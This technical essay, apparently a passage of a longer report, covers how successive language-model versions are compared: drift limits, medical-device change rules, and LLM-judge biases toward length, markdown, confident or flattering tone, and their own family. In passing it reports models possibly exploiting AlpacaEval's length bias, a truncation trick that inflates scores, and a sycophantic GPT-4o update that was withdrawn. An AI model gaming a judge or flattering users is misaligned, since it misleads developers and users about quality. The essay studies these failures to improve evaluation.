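A similar problem affects limits on training. Developers often restrict how far a round of training may move a model from a reference version. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible answer and grows as their probabilities move further apart. If the reference is the previous version, the measured divergence starts again from zero each round.

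The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. If training moves its mean by a distance d, then:

divergence = d² / 2

A step with a divergence of 0.02 moves the mean by 0.2. Ten such steps in the same direction move it by 2, so the divergence from the original is 2² / 2, or 2.0, while the divergences of the ten steps add up to only 0.2. The divergence after n equal steps in one direction is n² times that of a single step. A random draw from the new curve is higher than a random draw from the original 56% of the time after one step and 92% of the time after ten.

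A limit of 0.02 measured from the original would rule out the second step, which brings the total divergence to 0.08. It would rule out the step even if it were an improvement, because divergence doesn't measure quality. A developer who freezes the reference therefore needs a limit large enough to allow all the changes intended over the whole series of updates. Language models are far more complicated than a bell curve, but for small changes their divergence also grows roughly with the square of the change.

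The direction of the steps matters as much as their size. If each of the ten steps goes left or right at random, the expected divergence from the original is 0.2, the sum of the divergences for the individual steps. If the steps alternate between left and right, the mean ends where it started.

Losses in quality can cancel in the same way, which is the best reason to doubt that bio-creep is inevitable. If each of 20 updates randomly raises or lowers accuracy by one point, the total change is typically about 4.5 points in either direction, not a loss of 20. An approval rule that blocks the largest losses would make a net gain more likely. The margin permits deterioration but doesn't cause it, so a steady decline would need another cause.

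Feng and colleagues list several things that might steadily push successive models in one direction. A manufacturer may want a simpler or cheaper model that uses fewer measurements, or may repeatedly fit its models too closely to the training data. For language models, the push could come from training every version towards the same goal, such as pleasing users, with a small loss each time in something else. Experiments are needed to find out whether repeated training gradually reduces safety in this way.

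### Which version the FDA uses for comparison

US guidance on medical AI now recommends comparing a modified device with more than one earlier version. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing future modifications and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the agency's August 2025 guidance keeps this mechanism. The December 2024 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, and assessing the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. The company sets its criteria in advance and should not release a modification that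 fails them. These are recommendations, and a company may propose another approach.

In the 20-update example, the two comparisons together would catch the decline at version 2. They would be less effective if the device had improved first. Suppose the original scored 70% on both measures, a later version reached 80%, and the same series of small losses then began. With a margin of 5 points, the first 15 updates would pass both comparisons and erase most of the gain. A comparison with every approved version would stop the decline at the second update. A company could also prevent the decline by setting stricter criteria as its device improved.

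Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, known as the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, if a device has been changed under one of these plans, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the changes can be a predicate. Once the agency has cleared the updated device in a new application, however, that version can also become a predicate, according to the FDA's 2024 guidance. The predicate therefore stays the same while a company works within its plan but can change with each new clearance, when the FDA has a chance to review the accumulated changes.

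China's medical device regulator compares a retrained device with its last registered version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a company that retrains a device on new data must apply again if its performance differs from that version's by a statistically significant amount. The company can handle smaller changes internally. The reference changes only at registration, so minor updates can't move it. But statistical significance depends partly on the size of the test, so a company that tests on few patients could treat a fairly large loss as minor.

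## Experiments on judges: length, style and tone

A judge's preference for long answers biases the comparison only if one version writes longer answers than the other. Developers often train a model on the choices of judges who like long, well-formatted answers, and the newer version may then write more of them. If it does, the bias favours the newer version at every update.

### Why the bias does not cancel

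Suppose each update makes a model's answers longer, and the extra length adds 0.2 to the log-odds that a judge prefers the new version. If nothing else changes, every update wins 55% of its comparisons with the previous version. Now suppose the content also gets slightly worse each time, which subtracts 0.1 from the log-odds. Every update still wins 52.5%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, after ten updates this judge will prefer the latest version to the original on 73% of prompts, but a judge without length bias would prefer it on only 27%. Comparing the latest version directly with the original won't reveal the decline if the same judge is used.

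Training on a judge's choices can lengthen a model's answers even if nobody asks for length. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and had GPT-4 Turbo pick the clearer, more correct and more engaging one. They trained the model on these choices with five methods, and all five made its answers longer, by 156 to 484 characters on average. But when the judged answers came from other models, four of the five methods made the model's answers shorter.

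Collecting more verdicts doesn't reveal how much of a win comes from length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for competitors that each have one fixed quality and one fixed length. The verdicts depend only on each competitor's apparent strength:

apparent strength = quality + c × length

Here c measures the judge's length bias. If c rises by any amount and each competitor's quality falls by that amount times its length, every apparent strength stays the same. A series of wins is therefore equally consistent with better answers and with longer ones. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two explanations. The researchers could separate them by showing the judge the same content at two different lengths.

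### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval, the test that compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo, has more to work with, because a model's answers vary in length from one instruction to the next. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used this variation to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts on 805 instructions. With simplified symbols, it is:

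log-odds of a win = M + L × tanh(d / s) + I × g

- M is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off, so making an already much longer answer longer still has little effect.
- L is the effect of length on the verdicts for this model.
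- g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which the researchers estimated from all the models together. I is the difference in how the two models respond to that difficulty.

The researchers then set d to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the predicted chance of winning across all instructions. If M and the instruction term are both zero and L is 0.8, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 65% chance of winning. At equal length the chance is 50%, so the whole advantage in this formula comes from length.

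To see how easily length could change a score, the team asked the models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the resulting win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers:

| Model | Win rate: concise | Win rate: usual | Win rate: detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Length-controlled: usual | Length-controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
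| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

The GPT-4 Turbo row compares a model with itself. A one-sentence request for detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%. xAI reported a similar rate, 64.78%, for Grok 4.1 against its predecessor on live traffic. Some of the added detail may have been useful, but the model was the same. Length control reduced the gap between the concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained 5 points from the request for detail.

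The correction changed the leaderboard too. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged about 1,400 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A preference-trained version of the open model Mistral, whose answers averaged about 2,600 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues note that open models may have been trained to score well on AlpacaEval, and that the results are consistent with these models having exploited its length bias.

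The corrected scores also matched human rankings more closely. Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters may themselves favour long answers, so matching their rankings closely doesn't prove that the length bias is gone.

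### When the lengths barely overlap

Length control needs some prompts on which the two models write answers of similar length. Suppose the previous version always writes 150 to 250 words and the new one always writes 400 to 600. The regression then has to estimate how the new version would do at equal length from answers that are all much longer. The new version's wins could come from quality or length, and the verdicts would provide little evidence of which.

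D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their experiments. They trained Llama 3 on answers from a stronger model, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7 points. They considered this suspiciously high because, on two versions of a test with known answers, the model improved by averages of only 0.5 and 2.7 points over the training run. They didn't check how much the answer lengths overlapped, but they suggest prompting a model for shorter and longer answers when the overlap is poor.

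A safeguard in the AlpacaEval formula may make the problem worse. Without it, someone could cheat by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that makes the regression attribute results to the model's quality before length, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2%. But if a new version wins with answers that are always longer, the same penalty would tend to make the regression attribute those wins to quality.

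This is one reason to compare neighbouring versions. If each update lengthens the answers only slightly, the two versions' answer lengths overlap on many prompts, so the correction has enough evidence. A comparison between the first version and the tenth is more likely to need extrapolation.

Even with good overlap, a length correction can remove a real advantage along with the bias, because longer answers sometimes win by containing more useful information. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that their own correction, which assumes that quality and length are unrelated, helped less as the correlation between the two grew. It began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. It also did harm when a simulated judge had no bias to correct, identifying 79% of the best answers, compared with 86% for a simple model without the correction.

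### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People respond to presentation as well. LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to its human votes. *Does style matter?* (August 2024) reports that the ranking changed after LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low.

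A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, observes that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. It adds controls for emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena (LMArena's current name) cautions that these corrections are observational. Cheerful answers may also be better, and votes alone can't fully separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

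### Two studies that disagree about length

More recent experiments give conflicting results on whether language models still have a length bias when they act as judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. Every judge scored below 0.011, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. The researchers conclude that, under standard instructions, people checking a judge no longer need to make length bias their first priority, though they warn against generalising from one set of instructions.

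Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead used pairs of answers with the same content. A language model wrote 50 short answers and an expansion of each that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge should declare a tie, so Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. In 16 pairs the expansion was shorter than the original, and the scores below use actual length. Another 50 pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and a positive score on these means the judge preferred markdown.

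All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 in the other study, so the choice of judges can't explain the disagreement:

| Judge | Length bias (Soumik) | Markdown bias (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
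| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Without ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer answer 72% of the time. One line in Soumik's paper describes all five judges as preferring short answers, but the paper's length-based results contradict that line.

MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation between length and score can be low because the longer answers were worse, or high because they were better. Soumik's pairs come closer to isolating length, but there are only 50. The 95% margin on each score is up to about ±0.28, so the results for GPT-4o, Claude and even Gemini Flash could be due to chance. The results for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large for that. Elaboration might also make an answer clearer, in which case some of the preference for longer answers would be deserved.

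### Could pooling both orders hide the bias?

The very low correlations may be an artefact of the calculation. Norman and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and defined the length difference as the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. If a judge always picks the longer answer and the first answer in a pair is 100 words longer, the difference is +100 and the verdict is "first". After the swap, the verdict is "second".

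If the researchers also changed the difference to −100, both orders show the same preference for length and pooling them does no harm. If they left it at +100, the same difference is paired once with "first" and once with "second", so the two results cancel and even this extreme judge shows a correlation of zero. The paper doesn't state which they did.

The correlations are suspiciously close to zero. The study uses 2,391 MT-Bench pairs. With that many, a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to length would typically show a correlation about 0.02 above or below zero by chance, but all 21 judges came within 0.0103. This doesn't prove that something is wrong, because the judges rated the same pairs and their chance errors are therefore related. The researchers plan to release every verdict with the order of the answers, so others could check.

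### Which judges still prefer longer answers

Other experiments also suggest that length bias persists in some of these judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more often a judge favours the longer answer than people do. Subtracting the human preference accounts for any cases where the longer answer is better. The excess was 9.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 11.3 for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models favoured longer answers about 2 points less than people did. When people rated two answers as equal but a judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a developer who tests a judge in one language can't assume it has the same bias in another.

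The effect of length also depends on what the added text contains. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to a terse one with the same content, though it penalised obvious filler. Across 15 judges, the bias towards empty elaboration was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. A developer who uses a cheap judge at every checkpoint may therefore get more length bias than one who uses an expensive judge only before release.

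A judge might also penalize padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It instructed the judges to ignore length and order, and swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Because padding can look either thorough or long-winded, the study padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. If a judge penalizes padding, a new version that pads its answers could lose to a more concise predecessor, which would distort the comparison in the opposite direction from a preference for longer answers.

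### A preference for markdown

Soumik's results are more uniform on formatting than on length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content, and the study showed each pair in both orders to rule out a preference for one position. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so correcting for length alone would miss much of its bias.

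Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some of this preference might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and one other person judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests the formatting made little consistent difference to them.

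The bias was strongest on technical subjects. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no overall preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. An update that adds headings and bullet points could therefore raise a model's win rate on mathematics even if its calculations are no more accurate.

Changing the judge's instructions only partly helped. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. If a developer changes the instructions between two releases, the direction of the judge's bias may also change.

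### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether tone affects direct comparisons more than separate scores. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer in a new tone and asked the judge again. The rewriter made the answer more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more polite and agreeable, but had to leave facts, figures and even mistakes unchanged. Four open models judged the answers both by comparing them directly and by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7.

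| Change to the losing answer | Preference reversed: direct comparison | Preference reversed: separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A self-relative win rate relies on direct comparison, which is the more easily swayed method. If an update made a model sound more confident without making it more accurate, a judge comparing the two checkpoints could record a clear improvement. Flattery is a practical concern too, since it led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

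Some of the 35% may have causes other than tone. The experiment had no control in which the rewriter rephrased the answer without changing its tone, and a judge with only a weak preference might reverse its choice after any rewrite. Separate scores may also seem robust because they are less sensitive. When the researchers gave the judges answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, separate scores were tied in 85 to 93% of cases and direct comparisons in 2 to 7%. A tie was the right result, but a judge that gives most answers the same score may also miss a small real improvement.

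Another part of the study suggests that separate scoring can detect differences in quality while being less swayed by an assertive tone. The researchers paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. Both methods usually identified the better answer. After the rewriter made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring held steady. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on direct comparisons.

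The study used open models from 2024 as judges and left out GPT models. More recently, Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of tone on eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text and cost far less than ordinary language models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These judges penalised emotion, at least in answers to mathematics and science questions. A warmer new version could therefore lose to its predecessor under such a judge even if its answers were just as correct.

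### Judges and their own family's answers

A language model used as a judge may also favour its own answers or those of other models from the same developer. When it compares two versions from that developer, a general preference for the developer's models benefits both and should largely cancel out. This is an advantage over comparison with an outside baseline, where the preference benefits only one side. The advantage disappears if the judge is one of the two versions and prefers its own answers.

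*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so a blind comparison is a weak safeguard. The judges seem to favor the kind of answer they write.

Other studies find no consistent pattern of self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. It also cites research suggesting that when questions have checkable solutions, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.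 But another study it cites found that judges that never saw their own answers still favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

An absolute benchmark, which scores answers separately, can have the same bias if a language model does the scoring. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families judged whether individual answers were acceptable. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers, the paper found that judges were modestly less likely to reject an answer from their own family.

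The effect may not matter much when the models being compared differ widely. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three judges produced the same ranking. Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. Two successive versions of a model usually differ much less, so a smaller bias could change the result.

Such a bias could also develop during training. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves. If a developer trains a new version on a judge's feedback, the new version's answers may become more like the judge's. The same judge could then prefer it to the previous version partly because of that resemblance.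 A judge not used in training would be less likely to show this bias, unless it has similar preferences to the first judge.

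## Experiments on judges: telling near-identical models apart

Successive public releases can differ widely in quality, as the win rates reported for Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest. Checkpoints from the same training run are usually much closer, so a judge may see two almost equally good answers on most prompts. The judge's errors can then decide the result, though they would hardly matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

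### Sampling error and the best of many checkpoints

At a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error on a 500-prompt test without ties is about 4.4 percentage points, and narrowing it to one point would take about 9,600 prompts. A new version whose true win rate is 52% would score below 50% in about 17% of 500-prompt tests, and its developer might then discard a real improvement.

Picking the best of many checkpoints biases its score upward. Suppose a team saves 16 checkpoints, each exactly as good as the previous version, and tests each one on its own 500 prompts. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 54%, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one checkpoint will score above 54.4% and look significantly better. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it in public leaderboards, which tend to overestimate the winning model's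 true performance. The bias shrinks if the team tests every checkpoint on the same prompts, because the checkpoints then share some of the same luck.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the program kept the best of four rewrites if it scored higher than the current instruction. They estimated the real gain on 600 separate questions that weren't used for selection. In the first round, the gain on the selection test exceeded this estimate by an average of 9.1 points when the test had 16 questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. These questions had correct answers and the models' weights never changed, so the figures don't carry over directly to preferences between checkpoints.

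Selection can even hide a decline. Suppose every candidate's true win rate against the version in use is only 49%. If a team tests four candidates, each on 500 fresh prompts, at least one will score above 50% more than three-quarters of the time. If the team releases the best one whenever that happens, it can report a win for every release. Yet if the Bradley-Terry model holds, after 20 releases the newest version would win only about 31% of comparisons with the first. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result for tests that use new questions each time. In their own experiments, which reused the same questions, a decline appeared in exploratory runs but not in the later preregistered ones. An instruction that had scored well on those questions by luck may have been hard to replace.

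The remedy is to compare the chosen checkpoint with the previous version again, on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Ratings from human voters also have sampling error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two identical checkpoints in Chatbot Arena under different names. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 52.4%, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement.

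### When both answers come from the same model

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but judges also become less consistent as the answers become more similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version of their test, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted how often a judge's two verdicts on the same pair disagreed.

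| Judge | Disagreement: six different models | Disagreement: one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 judges. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions from each version. A different person saw each order, so disagreements between them reflect differences in taste as well as the effect of order.

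Comparing a model's answers with one another is like comparing two checkpoints when the update between them changed nothing. A real update would usually give the judge more differences to detect, so these figures probably overstate how hard it is to compare most new versions with old ones. No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how consistently judges compare actual successive checkpoints. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows a model through successive steps of training, but its judges compare the model at each step with GPT-4o rather than with the previous step.

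### How often preferences run in a circle

Inconsistent verdicts could in principle produce the circle described earlier, in which each of three versions beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Xu and colleagues looked for such circles among 20 models by comparing the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt and pair of models, they asked the judge twice with the answers in each order and averaged the four probabilities it gave. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

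They then took three models at a time, in four groups chosen by AlpacaEval score, and counted the prompts on which the three results could not come from a single ranking. This happens, for example, when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. The table shows the share of prompts with inconsistent results, first with the tie rule and then without it. Without the rule, the first kind of inconsistency is almost the only one possible.

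| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind: Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close: Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

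With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistency roughly doubled when the models were close, and the number of prompts with full circles rose from 2 to 23. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on at least about 21% of prompts in every group. Its verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the answers that averaging the results from both orders often gave a figure near 50%, which counted as a tie.

Order also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency. In the group of close models, only about 60% of its comparisons favoured the same model in both orders. It was inconsistent on 68 prompts, and on 67 of them at least one of the three comparisons changed with the order. On the other prompt, all three preferences were stable but contradicted one another.

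However, when Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all the prompts, no cycle remained in any of the 1,140 possible groups of three models. One appeared only when they used a single verdict per prompt with the answers in random order. In that cycle, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Studies of newer judges disagree about how common circles are on individual texts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays in both orders, and 0.0% of the groups of three formed full circles in all 12 runs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, found circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It leaves out cases where one answer has already beaten both others, which raises its rates because those cases can't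 contain a circle. The results from Feng, Wang and colleagues are closer to Brocai and Becker's. On answers from a single model, about 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to fit one ranking, and at least 3.75 of those changes are needed just to make the judge's verdicts agree across the two orders.

The cycle argument is therefore weaker in practice than in theory. Circular preferences on a few prompts don't make the overall ranking of versions circular, because consistent prompts usually outnumber circular ones. But successive versions may be closer together than even the closest group in that study, and sampling error alone can then produce a circle. If three versions are equally good and a team compares each pair on separate prompts, the results will form a circle about a quarter of the time. A developer who finds a circle should repeat the comparisons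 on more prompts before concluding that the judge's preferences are circular.

### Repeating the same comparison fifty times

A judge can also change its verdict when the question, answers and instructions stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and separately scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

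The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6% across the two judges, but it varied widely between questions. For each judge, 8 to 10 of the 29 questions had no flips, and 8 had a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

When the same judges scored each answer separately, the scores barely differed. The average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. Many questions with almost equal scores still had high flip rates. A single verdict on one of those questions picks a winner even though the scores give little reason to prefer either answer.

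Because the order varied between repeats, the flip rate mixes random variation with the effect of order. Yagubyan also reports that on 72% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini usually favoured answer A. Yagubyan interprets this as a bias towards the first answer, but GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A, so the judge may have been favouring its own writing. The study is small and uses two inexpensive judges from one company, on pairs of answers that the author chose because they were close in quality. Such pairs are harder to judge than most, but they are a reasonable substitute for answers from two neighbouring checkpoints.

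Random flips in a judge's verdicts favour neither version, but they make an improvement look smaller. If a judge would prefer the new version on 60% of prompts without any flips, randomly flipping 13.6% of its verdicts lowers the measured win rate to about 57%.

### Position bias in current judges

The 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues also measured position bias. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and its bias was the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If a judge chose the first answer 69% of the time and a team always put the new version first, an update that changed nothing would score 69%.

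A judge's verdicts can depend on the order of the answers even if it has almost no overall position bias, because it may favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. Researchers therefore also benefit from knowing how often a verdict stays the same when the order is reversed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges assess 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders. They repeated the procedure twice more on 500 of the pairs.

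| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same result in all three repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% |

Even the most consistent judge gave a different result after the swap on more than one pair in ten. The nine models that wrote the answers differed considerably in quality, so judges could well be less consistent when comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

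The direction of the bias depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and the one shown first in both orders on only one. Brocai and Becker found that when GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts and 3% of the time on student essays. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from every later test.

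Brocai and Becker argue that critics overstate the importance of these reversals, because they mostly affect pairs where either verdict would be reasonable. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 96% of the pairs that people rated furthest apart and 66% of the closest ones. Errors on close pairs have little effect on a ranking of many texts. But a developer comparing two checkpoints may have mostly close pairs, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that these matter more when the models perform similarly.

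### What swapping, repeating and ties can repair

Showing each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either version, but it can't recover a preference that the bias hid. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, using both orders instead of a random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent results by up to 44%, but by only 17% in the group of close models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased inconsistent results because so many of the averages became ties.

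Repeating a verdict reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's study, one verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and it took 11 repeats to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 repeats to reach 90%. Setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If a team wants only the overall win rate, it is usually better off using the extra verdicts on new prompts, since repeats don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Repeats are more useful for finding which answers got worse.

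Repetition can't correct a stable bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, with a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Repetition also doesn't help if the judge consistently favours different answers from the ones users prefer. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where human voters preferred one by at least 60% to 40%. Two of the cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reliably picked the voters' favourite on 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, failed to do so on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

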